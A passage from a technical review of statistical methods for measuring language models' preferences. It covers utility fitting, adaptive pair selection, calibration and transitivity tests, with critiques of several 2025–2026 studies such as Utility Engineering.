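Now suppose the researcher collects 20 answers per pair, and the dentist joke always beats the other two, while the parrot joke always beats the ghost joke. These answers show the order of the jokes but not how far apart their scores are. If the dentist joke is 3 points ahead of the parrot joke, the probability of 20 wins out of 20 is 0.38. At 5 points it is 0.87, and at 10 it is 0.999. The likelihood keeps rising as the differences grow, so no finite set of scores fits best, and any scores in the right order fit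 almost perfectly if they are far enough apart.

Fitting software still returns finite numbers, usually because of regularisation, a rule that penalises extreme scores. One simple form adds a fraction of a win to each side of every pair before fitting. For the three jokes, the result depends heavily on the size of that fraction:

| Wins added to each side | Distance between neighbouring jokes |
|---|---|
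| 0.1 | 4.62 |
| 0.5 | 3.05 |
| 1 | 2.40 |

The distances also depend on which other jokes are in the study. Suppose the researcher adds a fourth joke that always loses to the parrot joke and always beats the ghost joke. With half a win added to each side, the distance between the parrot and ghost jokes grows from 3.05 to 5.08, although the parrot joke still wins all 20 of its comparisons with the ghost joke.

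The rule for handling unparseable responses can have the same effect as regularisation. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), which reuses the method of *Utility Engineering*, counts each one as half a vote for each option, while Chawla and colleagues discard them. If x wins 18 responses, y wins none and two are unparseable, counting half votes gives x a win rate of 0.95 and a utility difference of 2.94, whereas discarding the two responses gives a rate of 1 and an infinite difference.

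Reading token probabilities can help measure strong preferences, since choice rates of 0.99 and 0.9999 look the same in 20 samples but correspond to utility differences of 4.6 and 9.2.

### Utility Engineering

*Utility Engineering* applied these methods on a large scale. Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, or an asteroid devastating the Earth. In each prompt, they presented two outcomes as observations about the world, labelled "Option A" and "Option B". They asked, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and told the model to answer with only "A" or "B".

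For each pair of outcomes, the researchers collected ten answers in each presentation order and combined all 20 into one choice rate. Critics dispute this step because it can hide strong position effects. The researchers then fitted a Thurstone model that gave each outcome its own mean and variance, for a total of 1,000 parameters across 500 outcomes. They report that collecting more than 20 answers per pair had little effect on the utilities.

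The fit used 8,965 of the 124,750 possible pairs, about 7%. This required about 179,000 answers per model instead of 2.5 million, and each outcome appeared in about 36 pairs.

The fit was tested on randomly chosen pairs left out of the fitting. Held-out accuracy is the share of these pairs for which the outcome with the higher fitted utility was also the one the model chose more often. It was 92.0% for GPT-4o. For a simulated model that answered "A" or "B" at random, it was 50.3%, so the method doesn't find a ranking where none exists.

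They also report average confidence, the average share of answers that went to the more popular option in each pair. GPT-4o's was 90.3%, and the random model's was 58.7%. The random model had no preferences, but 20 tosses of a fair coin split unevenly by chance, and the larger side averages 58.8%. An average confidence of 60% from 20 answers is therefore close to what random answers would produce.

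Across the models Mazeika and colleagues tested, held-out accuracy and average confidence both rose with general ability, with correlations of 0.76 and 0.87 respectively. They describe this as coherence emerging with scale, but in these comparisons they measure scale by score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, rather than by number of parameters.

A model with a consistent ranking can still have low accuracy if its preferences are weak. If its true choice rate is 0.55, for example, the less preferred option wins the majority of 20 answers about a quarter of the time, and even perfect utilities would fail to predict those majorities. Confidence rises with ability, which suggests that weak preferences partly explain why less capable models have lower accuracy.

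Mazeika and colleagues also looked for the utilities inside the networks. They trained linear probes, simple formulas that predict the mean and variance of an outcome's utility from the network's internal activity as it processes the description. The probes predicted choices at close to chance for Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, but almost as well as the fitted utilities for Llama 3.3 70B. This shows that the larger network's internal activity contains information that can predict its choices. It is weaker evidence that the network uses a single utility to choose, since a probe could also combine separate features such as money, danger and effort.

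### Comparing only some of the pairs

Building a utility scale doesn't require comparing every pair of options. For 500 options, the minimum is 499 pairs, if they link all the options into one network. Ameli and colleagues assume that the compared pairs do this. If a researcher compares jokes only with jokes and cities only with cities, adding 10 to every joke's score doesn't change the prediction for any tested pair, so the data don't determine whether the model prefers a particular joke to a particular city.

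Even a connected network can leave a distance very uncertain. Suppose ten options form a chain, in which the researcher compares the first with the second, the second with the third, and so on. Each of the nine links has 20 samples and a choice rate close to 50%. The variance of an estimated log-odds is about

1 / (n p(1 − p)) = 1 / (20 × 0.25) = 0.2

so each link has a standard error of √0.2 = 0.45. The distance between the two ends is the sum of nine independent estimates. Its variance is 1.8 and its standard error is 1.34. With 20 direct comparisons of the two end options, the standard error would have been 0.45. If the fitted distance from one end to the other is 0, the 95% interval runs from about −2.6 to 2.6. The model might therefore pick the first option anywhere from 7% to 93% of the time.

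The chain uses 180 samples, and other networks get more out of the same number:

| Network of ten options | Pairs tested | Samples per pair | Largest standard error for any pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 9 | 20 | 1.34 |
| Ring (the chain with its ends joined) | 10 | 18 | 0.75 |
| One option compared with all the others | 9 | 20 | 0.63 |
| Every pair | 45 | 4 | 0.45 |

Variances in these networks combine like electrical resistances. They add up along a path, and additional paths between two options reduce the total. Because of these additional paths, four samples of every pair give each distance the same standard error as 20 direct comparisons. These standard errors cover only sampling noise, so they would understate the uncertainty in a study with one wording.

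Intermediate options are useful for measuring large distances. Suppose the true distance between the ends is 6, divided equally among the nine links. The first option would then beat the last 99.75% of the time, and 20 direct comparisons would all give the same answer about 95% of the time. Unanimous answers set no upper limit on the distance. The chain's standard error would be about 1.4, because the choice rate in each link would still be only 66%.

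However, this relies on the assumption that distances add up, which a chain can't test because its nine distances can reproduce any nine choice rates exactly. Finding a misfit like the one in study 2 requires at least one closed loop of comparisons.

### Choosing which pairs to test

The simplest way to avoid choosing which pairs to test is to test them all. With 100 options, this takes 99,000 answers, at 20 answers for each of the 4,950 pairs.

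With fewer answers, a researcher can pick pairs at random, but some options will then appear in too few pairs by chance. If 1,000 pairs are drawn at random from 500 options, each option appears in four pairs on average, but about nine options appear in none. A balanced design avoids this by pairing every option with the same number of others.

An adaptive design uses the answers so far to choose the next pairs. Its main advantage is that it can concentrate on close pairs, where each answer gives more information about the difference between the two scores. If one option wins with probability p, that information is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for an even pair, 0.09 when p is 90% and about 0.01 when p is 99%. One answer about an even pair therefore gives about as much information as 25 answers about a pair where one option wins 99% of the time.

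Mazeika and colleagues' procedure for 500 outcomes balances closeness against coverage:

1. Link the outcomes in a random network that gives each one two partners. Query these 500 pairs and fit the Thurstone model.
2. For every untested pair, calculate the distance between the two fitted means, and count how many pairs the two outcomes have already appeared in.
3. Keep the pairs that are in the lowest 10% for distance and also in the lowest 20% for that count. If there are too few, relax both limits by a factor of 1.5.
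4. Draw up to 500 of the remaining pairs at random. If there are fewer than 500, add other untested pairs at random.
5. Query the new pairs, refit the model and return to step 2, for about 17 rounds in total.

The starting network usually consists of several separate loops, so the distances between outcomes in different loops are meaningless in the first fit. Later rounds join the loops, partly because step 2 accounts for how often each outcome has appeared.

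An optional last step adds invented answers for untested pairs whose outcome the fitted model predicts confidently, then refits that model. The invented answers contain no new information about the language model, so counting them as data would overstate how well the evidence supports the scores.

Mazeika and colleagues report that adaptive selection was more accurate than random selection for the same number of queries, but they don't say by how much or how many queries it saved. For a rough upper limit, suppose the options' true scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3. Then p(1 − p) averages about 0.09 for random pairs, roughly a third of its value for an even pair. Concentrating on close pairs could therefore save at most about two thirds of the answers, and less if the options are closer together. The real saving would be smaller because the researcher doesn't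 know at first which pairs are close, and because a network of only close pairs resembles a long chain.

Adaptive designs differ in what they are meant to find out:

- **A scale for all the options.** *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) compares 500 concepts in five rounds, with five partners per concept in each round, for a total of 12,500 comparisons. It reads token probabilities instead of counting answers, and its Thurstone model gives every concept the same variance.
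- **A ranking of films.** *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) first aims for at least 15 comparisons per film and then pairs films with similar scores. It used 4,000 comparisons in each of five runs for each of eight models.
- **The single best option.** *Duel-Evolve* (2026), a method for improving a model's answers, describes a procedure that draws two candidates according to their current probability of being the best. It spends few comparisons on weak candidates, so it would be a poor way to measure the bottom of a scale.

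In the film study, films that did well early received more comparisons, so their scores were more precise. The rankings from the five runs agreed closely, which suggests that the choice of pairs had little effect on the order. But agreement between runs can't rule out an error that affects all of them, such as a bias toward titles in a certain position.

The pairs held out to test the scale should be random, because adaptive selection picks pairs that are closer in utility than average and so harder to predict. Accuracy on those pairs would understate how well the scale predicts choices across the whole set. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* sets aside 5% of the pairs before adaptive selection starts. It requires a held-out accuracy of at least 0.85, which all 28 model-subject combinations reached, but treats this only as a basic check. For outcomes about saving lives, it also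 checks whether saving more members of the same group receives a higher utility.

### The right winner with the wrong probability

Held-out accuracy measures only how often a fitted scale predicts the winning option, so a scale can get every winner right while its probabilities are badly wrong. Suppose the true choice rates for three pairs are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, and one scale predicts them perfectly. Multiplying its scores by four leaves the predicted winners unchanged but pushes the predicted probabilities too close to 1.

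| True choice rate | Prediction from correct scores | Prediction from scores multiplied by four |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.9998 |
| Accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Average log loss | 0.54 | 0.92 |

Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the scale assigned to the answer that occurred, so lower is better. Predicting 50% for every pair gives a log loss of 0.69. The stretched scale has a higher log loss than that, even though it correctly predicts the winner of every pair.

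The second scale is badly calibrated. A scale is well calibrated if options given an 80% chance of winning do win about 80% of the time. Stretching a scale changes only its calibration, but other errors also change the relative distances between options. For example, a scale can put the parrot joke close to the dentist joke when it belongs close to the ghost joke, and still get the winner of all three pairs right.

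Like the correlations between wordings, the accuracy is higher when the options differ greatly, even if the scale predicts close choices poorly. An accuracy of 92% on Mazeika and colleagues' 500 outcomes would therefore be hard to compare with 92% on fifty similar jokes.

This matters most for claims about how much more a model values one thing than another. In one of their best-known results, Mazeika and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. They obtained the utilities of saving different numbers of people in each country, and fitted the curve

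U(N) = a ln(N) + b

to each country's results, where N is the number of lives. The exchange rate is the ratio of the numbers that give equal utility. If both countries have the same a, a rate of ten to one means that their values of b differ by 2.3a. If the true difference were half as large, the rate would be about three to one. The order of the countries would be the same, and held-out accuracy might hardly change.

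Stretching the whole scale would not affect this exchange rate, because a and b would stretch together. But an error that changes small and large differences by different proportions could distort it. Averaging over option orders can cause such an error, because a strong position effect shrinks small differences proportionally more than large ones. The high held-out accuracy therefore supports the ranking of outcomes in *Utility Engineering* much better than it supports the exchange rates.

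A researcher can check calibration with the same held-out pairs. The simplest way is to group them by predicted probability and compare each group's average prediction with its observed choice rate. Each group needs many pairs, because the observed rate for a single pair is too noisy with only 20 answers. If the pairs with predictions near 0.9 have an observed rate of 0.75, the scale exaggerates the utility differences between their options. It also helps to report the log loss next to the accuracy, especially with the log loss of a coin toss as a baseline.

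## Are a model's choices consistent with a ranking?

A utility scale can look sensible even when the choices behind it don't fit any ranking. Suppose a model picks the dentist joke over the parrot joke, the parrot joke over the ghost joke, and the ghost joke over the dentist joke, each 60% of the time. These preferences form a cycle, but each joke wins as often as it loses, so Bradley–Terry gives all three the same score.

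Researchers can look for such cycles directly with tests of transitivity, which check whether any ranking could have produced the choices. These tests don't need a formula that links scores to choice rates.

### Three conditions on choice probabilities

A preference is transitive if preferring x to y and y to z implies preferring x to z. When choices vary from run to run, we need a version of this rule for probabilities. Let P(xy) be the probability of choosing x over y.

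Weak stochastic transitivity, the mildest form of stochastic transitivity, requires that if P(xy) and P(yz) are both at least 0.5, then P(xz) is also at least 0.5, where P(xy) is the probability that the model chooses x over y. If this holds for every three options, a researcher can rank all the options so that the model chooses each one over any lower one at least half the time.

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) adds a stricter condition, that the options can be put in one order where the higher option in every pair wins at least 90% of the time. If a model chooses one option 60% of the time in every pair, its choices can satisfy weak transitivity but not this condition.

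The third condition applies to a mixture of rankings. It is known as the triangle inequality:

P(xy) + P(yz) − P(xz) ≤ 1

For a single ranking, each probability is 0 or 1, so the left side can exceed 1 only if x is above y, y is above z and x is not above z, which no ranking allows. The left side for a mixture is a weighted average of the left sides for its rankings, so it can't exceed 1 either. The inequality must hold however we label the three options.

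Weak transitivity and the triangle inequality can each hold without the other, as two examples from Wasson and colleagues' paper show:

| P(xy), P(yz), P(xz) | Weak transitivity | Left side of the triangle inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0.5 | Holds | 1.5, so it fails |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.4 | Fails | 0.8, so it holds |

In the first row, x always beats y and y always beats z. Every ranking in a mixture would then have to put x above z, but x beats z only half the time.

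The second row shows the joke cycle from the start of this section, which a mixture of rankings can produce. Suppose that in ten choices the model draws the ranking dentist–parrot–ghost four times, and parrot–ghost–dentist, ghost–dentist–parrot and ghost–parrot–dentist twice each. The dentist joke beats the parrot joke in six of the ten rankings, the parrot joke beats the ghost joke in six, and the ghost joke beats the dentist joke in six. A cycle in the majority choices therefore means that no single ranking explains them all, but each individual choice may still follow a consistent ranking.

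With up to five options, choice probabilities that satisfy the triangle inequalities can always be produced by a mixture of rankings. With more options, they must also meet further conditions. For seven options, Wasson and colleagues listed all 5,040 possible rankings and used a computer to search for weights on them that would reproduce the measured probabilities.

The triangle inequality leaves little room when choices are nearly certain. Probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.97 easily meet the 90% condition, but the left side comes to 1.01, so no mixture of rankings fits them exactly. A pass-or-fail result treats this tiny excess like the excess of 0.5 in the table. (A fourth condition, strong stochastic transitivity, requires P(xz) to be at least as large as both P(xy) and P(yz) when those are at least 0.5, and Chawla and colleagues use it to test the independent-noise model.)

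### False alarms and weak tests

Sampling noise can create cycles that aren't in the choice probabilities. Suppose a model is indifferent among three jokes, and the researcher collects 21 answers per pair so that no pair can tie. Each pair's majority is then a coin toss. The three tosses have eight equally likely results, and two of them are cycles, so a quarter of such triples look intransitive. If the model were indifferent among fifty jokes, about 4,900 of the 19,600 triples would form cycles, and collecting 2,001 answers per pair instead of 21 would not lower this number.

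Slight preferences cause false alarms too. True probabilities of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.60 fit a ranking, but majorities from 21 answers per pair form a cycle about one time in six. The researcher therefore has to compare the number of observed cycles with the number that noise would produce. One way is to find the closest probabilities that meet the condition, simulate many sets of answers from them, and count how often the simulated answers are as inconsistent as the real ones.

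A test can also be too easy to pass. A chooser with no preferences could pick a winner for each pair at random, stick to those picks, and still fit a ranking by chance. With n options there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n! rankings, so its choices fit a ranking with probability n! / 2^(n(n − 1)/2).

| Options | Pairs | Possible sets of winners | Sets that fit a ranking | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
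| 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| 4 | 6 | 64 | 24 | 37.5% |
| 5 | 10 | 1,024 | 120 | 11.7% |
| 7 | 21 | 2,097,152 | 5,040 | 0.24% |

The test is therefore very weak for one triple but demanding for a full check of seven options. The triangle inequality is also easy to satisfy with three options. Three choice probabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1 satisfy it two thirds of the time.

Transitive choices are necessary for a preference ranking, but passing even a demanding check of transitivity doesn't prove that a model has one, because a habit can also produce transitive choices. For example, a model that always picks the joke that comes first in the alphabet makes perfectly transitive choices. A model that always answers "A" picks each option in a pair at a rate of exactly 0.5 once the researcher averages over both orders, which meets both weak transitivity and the triangle inequality. If the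 researcher shows each pair in only one order, always taken from the same list, a model that always picks the first option produces a ranking that matches the list.

### Ten Llama models and Tversky's gambles

*Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) tested language models on the kind of gambles that Tversky used to look for cycles in people's choices. It used five sets of five gambles, with three sets from Tversky and two from a later study. In one set, the first gamble pays $5.00 with a chance of 7/24 and the last pays $4.00 with a chance of 11/24. From each gamble to the next, the payoff falls and the chance rises in small, equal steps.

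Tversky designed such sets to lead people into cycles. Neighbouring gambles have almost the same chance of winning, so people may choose between them by the prize. The first and last gambles differ more visibly in their chances, so people may choose between those by the chance instead. But Tversky drew the chances as sectors of a disc, and the models were given them as numbers, so the effect may have been weaker for the models.

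The ten models were base and chat-trained versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Song and colleagues wrote each pair in both orders and in six formats. They gave the chance as a fraction or a percentage, and the prize with a dollar sign, with the word "dollars" or as a bare number. They ran each prompt with ten random seeds, for a total of 60,000 answers, then combined the two orders to get 20 answers per pair in each format.

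*Measuring the Stochastic Preferences of Language Models from Few Prompts* tests each set of answers with a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. Here it is the average probability of the answers under all choice rates that meet a condition, divided by their average probability under all possible choice rates. Values above 3.16 count as substantial evidence for the condition, values below 0.316 count as substantial evidence against it, and values in between are inconclusive.

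Of 600 Bayes factors, 11 counted against transitivity: ten against a mixture of rankings and one against weak transitivity. Seven of the 11 came from one model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, and none came from a base model. Six of the 11 came from prompts that combined percentages with dollar signs. The format of a question may therefore affect whether the answers look consistent, although six cases are too few to be sure.

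The low number of violations is only limited evidence that the models' choices follow a ranking, because a model that ignores what the gambles offer can also get strong support for the mixture condition. Song and colleagues calculate that, with five options, only about 12% of all possible choice rates meet weak transitivity and 5% meet the mixture condition. Because fewer choice rates meet the mixture condition, data that fit it comfortably get a higher Bayes factor. A model that always chose the gamble listed first would choose each gamble in a pair 10 times out of 20. Its Bayes factor would be nearly 20 for the mixture condition, which is strong support, and about 1 for weak transitivity, which is no support either way.

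A position effect of this kind could explain why the base models consistently favoured the mixture condition. Song and colleagues don't report the two orders separately, so the published results can't rule it out.

### Five models judge moral violations

Wasson and colleagues set a much harder test. They took seven moral principles from psychology: authority, emotional care, physical care, fairness, liberty, loyalty and sanctity. For each principle, they used one-sentence descriptions of violations, such as a boy throwing rocks at cows (physical care) or a former general declaring that he would never buy American products (loyalty). In each prompt, they presented two violations and asked which was morally worse, allowing only "1" or "2" as an answer.

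The descriptions are sorted into six blocks, from the most to the least severe, with one violation of each principle per block. Each block has 21 pairs, and each model saw every pair in both orders. A choice set is one model's 21 choice probabilities for one block in one order, so five models produced 60 sets. The probabilities were read from the first token, with reasoning turned off, so they contain no sampling noise.

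| Model | Weak transitivity | 90% condition | Mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| All five | 36 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 13 of 60 |

Wasson and colleagues conclude that most of the choice sets had weak or unstable orderings, but the choices still had a great deal of structure. The models passed the weak test in 36 of 60 sets (60%), whereas a chooser that picked winners at random would pass in 0.24%. GPT-5.2's two failures each came from one triple out of 35, and it was the same triple in both orders (authority, emotional care and loyalty, in the second block). DeepSeek also failed on that triple in both orders. This looks more like a real cycle than a position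 effect, although choice probabilities slightly above or below 0.5 would also count as a failure.

The mixture results are harder to interpret because the test is very strict when choices are nearly certain. GPT-5.2, the most decisive model, failed in seven of its 12 sets. The paper reports only whether each set passed, so a reader can't tell whether the failures were closer to 1.01 or 1.5 on the triangle inequality. It also gives no number for the tolerance that the computer search allowed.

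Reversing the order of the two situations gives the clearest evidence of instability. It changed the ranking, or the triples that violated it, in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and block. In eight combinations it changed whether the set met weak transitivity, and in five it changed whether the set met the mixture condition. GPT-5.2 gave the same result in both orders for three blocks, DeepSeek for one, and the other three models for none.

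The figure of 26 includes changes of very different sizes. In GPT-5.2's first block, two neighbouring principles swapped places. In Grok's fourth block, physical care fell from first place to sixth, and most of the ranking reversed. A strong position effect could produce both a ranking and its reversal. If the first presentation followed a fixed list of principles, a model that strongly favoured the first situation would rank the principles in list order, then in the opposite order when the situations were swapped. The paper doesn't describe how the principles were ordered, so some of the 36 passes may have come from position rather than moral judgement.

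Song and colleagues also counted a violation only when the answers gave substantial evidence of one, while Wasson and colleagues counted any departure from the condition. The models in the second study may therefore be no less consistent than the Llama models in the first. The investment choices that Buchanan and Foster studied also contained few cycles, perhaps because the model could compare two clear numbers, return and risk.

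### How pooling creates a ranking

Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's 12 probabilities for every pair of principles, over all six blocks and both orders. With these averages, four of the five models, all except Llama 4, met both weak transitivity and the mixture condition. All four ranked violations of physical care as the worst and violations of loyalty as the least bad. Gemini's averages met the mixture condition even though none of its 12 individual sets had.

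Averaging can produce this result from sets that all fail. In the table, each set lists P(xy), P(yz) and P(xz).

| Condition | First set | Second set | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of rankings | 1, 1, 0.5 (fails) | 0, 0, 0.5 (fails) | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 (holds) |
| Weak transitivity | 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 (fails) | 0.4, 0.4, 0.9 (fails) | 0.65, 0.55, 0.65 (holds) |
| Weak transitivity | 0.9, 0.6, 0.9 (holds) | 0.2, 0.9, 0 (holds) | 0.55, 0.75, 0.45 (fails) |

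The first row resembles a complete reversal between the two orders. The average sits in the middle of the range, where the triangle inequality is easily satisfied. Averaging can never break the mixture condition, because an average of mixtures of rankings is itself a mixture of rankings, but it can make the condition hold where it failed before. Averaging does not always preserve weak transitivity, so it can create a ranking, as in the second row, or destroy one, as in the third, which is Wasson and colleagues' own example.

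They call the pooled ranking an artefact and write that it matched none of the individual choice sets. But in their detailed results, GPT-5.2's pooled ranking is the same as its ranking in both orders of the fourth block. Still, a pooled ranking can pass every test even if the model never follows it on any particular set of questions.

The pooled ranking still reflects whatever the blocks have in common, including differences in severity. The descriptions came with severity ratings from a panel of people, who judged the physical-care violations worse than the loyalty violations in every block. Averaging those ratings over the six blocks gives the order physical care, sanctity, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty. The pooled ranking for GPT-5.2 and Gemini is the same except that liberty and emotional care are swapped. These two models may therefore have been responding, on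 average, to how bad each act was, without ranking the principles themselves.

It would help to separate the two kinds of pooling. Averaging over the two orders of the same pair removes an unwanted effect of position, while averaging over blocks combines different questions. The paper doesn't report the 30 sets that averaging only over order would produce. Those sets would show how much inconsistency remains once position is balanced, and Wasson and colleagues have published the probabilities needed to calculate them.

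The study has other limits as evidence about moral judgement. It used one wording and the labels "1" and "2" throughout. It excluded Claude because Anthropic's interface doesn't reveal token probabilities, and it tested no model with reasoning turned on. Wasson and colleagues also didn't check that the models associated each description with the intended principle. This matters for the rankings of principles but not for the tests of transitivity, which need only seven distinct options.

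### Tests with a known right direction

A transitivity test usually has no correct answer. For example, either of two jokes might be funnier. Researchers can make a sharper test by improving one option and leaving the other alone. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer a better version of A, written A⁺, to B.

This follows from the triangle inequality. If A⁺ always beats A, then P(A⁺A) is 1 and

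1 + P(AB) − P(A⁺B) ≤ 1

so P(A⁺B) must be at least as large as P(AB). Improving an option should never make the model choose it less often, a requirement known as monotonicity.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether a model's choices are consistent with a ranking in *Incoherent Values?*, using outcomes from *Utility Engineering*. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write seven versions of each outcome, forming a ladder from worst to best with the original in the middle. A ladder might run from a deep recession to a mild one, for example. Human reviewers flagged 35 ladders for revision, and GPT-5.5 then checked the order of the versions, which left 100 of 146 ladders.

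Each version faced the same 30 comparison statements, with ten answers in each order. One ladder and one comparison statement give a curve of seven win rates, so each model produced 3,000 curves. A curve passes if it never falls from one version to the next. The share that passed ranged from 10.1% to 80.1% across 16 model configurations, with an average of 59.5%. Six of the models ran both with and without reasoning:

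| Model | Curves that pass, reasoning off | Curves that pass, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

When the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time on average. The inconsistency appeared when they compared those versions with other outcomes.

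Reasoning raised the scores of all three GPT-5.4 models but lowered GLM-4.5's. Larger models didn't consistently score higher either, since GPT-5.4 Mini beat the full GPT-5.4 in both settings. Ajayi and colleagues take this as evidence against Mazeika and colleagues' claim that coherence grows with capability. The counterexample is real but small, and the two studies measured different things. Mazeika and colleagues relied on held-out accuracy, which can be high even if many win rates dip slightly.

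Flat curves count as passes, so a model can get a high pass rate by ignoring the improvements. Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate, but its average curves were notably flat, and with reasoning on, only 58.0% of its curves showed a statistically significant trend. Llama 3.1 8B passed on 60.0% of curves, and 81.5% of its curves showed a significant trend. Flat curves can be reasonable when the comparison statement is far better or far worse than every version, but they are weak evidence of consistency.

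The other weakness is that a single small dip makes a whole curve count as a failure. This probably explains the lowest score, 10.1%, from the base version of GLM-4.5. Ajayi and colleagues scored that model from its token probabilities, which almost never tie, so even a tiny drop counted as a failure. They counted the other models' answers at a temperature of 0, where repeated answers mostly agree and ties between neighbouring versions are common. Their finding that models did worst on personal freedom and religion is also fragile, because only three ladders dealt with personal freedom and only one with religion.

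### Consistency of stated prices

Prices allow a stricter test because they show how much the model values each option as well as which it prefers. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) asked models to state prices on behalf of a described user, such as a traveller who mainly wants a low fare. The paper assumes that an offer's benefit is the item's value to the user minus its price.

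Suppose a model estimates that a user would pay at most $300 for one hotel room and $380 for another. If the rooms cost $200 and $250, the user gains $100 from the first and $130 from the second. The second room's price would have to rise by $30 to make the offers equally good, and the model should give that figure when asked directly. If it says instead that the price would have to fall by $20, that answer implies the first room is the better offer, while its estimates imply the second is.

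Ford and colleagues compared these two methods on 48 pairs of flights, apartments and hotel rooms, with 15 answers to each question. Across six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the methods' results differed by more than sampling noise would explain in 42% to 88% of pairs. Most of these differences were only in amount. The methods led to clearly opposite recommendations in one to six of the 48 pairs, depending on the model.

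The single set of values that came closest to all of a model's answers still left a typical error of 1.6% to 6.1% of the average price for flights and apartments, and 19% to 45% for hotels. The hotel questions were artificial, combining ratings of 0.5, 2.8 and 5 stars with prices of $100, $550 and $1,000, so the larger errors may not apply to ordinary bookings.

The flight results show why a count of significant violations can mislead. Qwen 3.6 27B had the largest remaining error of the six models, at $18.40, but only 5 of its 18 flight comparisons were statistically significant. GPT-5.5 had a smaller error of $14.60, and all 18 of its comparisons were significant. This is probably because Qwen's answers varied more from run to run, which made its inconsistencies harder to detect.

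A third check is whether stated differences in value add up along a path of offers. If the second offer is worth $10 more than the first, and the third is worth $15 more than the second, then the third should be worth $25 more than the first. These sums conflicted with the direct answer less often than the two pricing methods conflicted with each other. But in a small follow-up with four paths, splitting a gradual change into more steps increased the error. For GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, the average error rose from 8% of the price with two steps to 36% with 16, as would happen if small errors in the same direction added up.

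These results reject a single set of dollar values for each user, but not every kind of consistent preference. For example, the assumption that benefit equals value minus price doesn't account for tight budgets, and a user with little money might reasonably value a price cut more when the room is expensive. Ford and colleagues used one wording for each type of question. They included no human participants, so the study doesn't establish whether people would be more consistent.

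Economists can also test consistency without asking for a price, by having someone spend a fixed budget at different prices. Suppose a model has $10 to spend. When apples cost $1 and oranges $2, it buys two apples and four oranges. When the prices are swapped, it buys four apples and two oranges. Each time it spends the full $10, although the other basket would have cost only $8. The first purchase implies that the model prefers the first basket and the second implies the opposite, so no stable ranking in which more fruit is better can explain both. We can measure the violation by how much we have to relax the test to remove it. Here, the contradiction disappears if we treat a basket as rejected only when it cost less than 80% of the budget. As with transitivity, the test can be too easy. Suppose the second budget can buy everything the first could and more. If the model spends all of it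 on a basket it couldn't afford before, that choice can't contradict the first. The researcher therefore has to pick prices that make some baskets affordable only in the first round and others only in the second.

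## Does the variation come from noise or from several rankings?

An independent-noise model and a mixture of rankings can each produce any choice rate for a single pair, so researchers can tell them apart only by examining how the rates for different pairs relate to each other.

Chawla and colleagues did this for seven models with public weights: DeepSeek-R1 14B, GPT-OSS 20B, Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 4 31B, OLMo 3 7B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Qwen 3.6 35B. They had each model compare 50 jokes, 50 people in Moral Machine dilemmas, 50 US cities and 50 isotopes, and presented every pair under four wordings and in both orders. The paper doesn't give the number of samples per condition, so readers can't work out how precise each choice rate is.

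### Strong stochastic transitivity

The study's main test uses strong stochastic transitivity, which requires that if P(xy) and P(yz) are both at least 0.5, P(xz) is at least as large as the larger of them. For example, if the dentist joke beats the parrot joke 70% of the time and the parrot joke beats the ghost joke 80% of the time, the dentist joke must beat the ghost joke at least 80% of the time.

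Bradley–Terry always meets this condition, and so does any model that adds noise from the same distribution to every option's score. In such a model, the choice rate depends only on the difference between the two options' scores and rises with it. The dentist joke's lead in score over the ghost joke is the sum of its lead over the parrot joke and the parrot joke's lead over the ghost joke, so it is at least as large as either.

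When P(xz) is too low, Chawla and colleagues call the shortfall a deficit. They average the deficits over all 19,600 triples in a task. Sampling noise creates some deficits even when the true choice rates meet the condition, so they estimate how much to expect:

1. Calculate each option's average win rate against all the others, known as its Borda count.
2. Fit the non-decreasing curve that best predicts a pair's choice rate from the difference between the two Borda counts.
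3. Simulate 1,000 sets of answers from this curve, with as many answers per pair as in the real data.
4. Compare the real average deficit with the simulated ones.

The observed deficit was larger than noise would explain in nearly all combinations of model and task. Pooling several wordings could have caused this, so Chawla and colleagues repeated the test on each of the eight combinations of wording and order. They report results for 27 of the 28 combinations of model and task. In all 27, the deficit was significantly larger than noise would explain under every wording and order. The p-value was usually 0.001, the lowest that 1,000 simulations allow.

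The median excess over the eight conditions ranged from 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 on cities to 0.092 for OLMo on the Moral Machine. The smallest, two hundredths of a percentage point, is statistically significant but makes no practical difference. The simulated deficits are approximate because the argument for using Borda counts assumes that the options' scores are close together. When they aren't, two pairs with the same difference in scores can have different gaps in Borda count.

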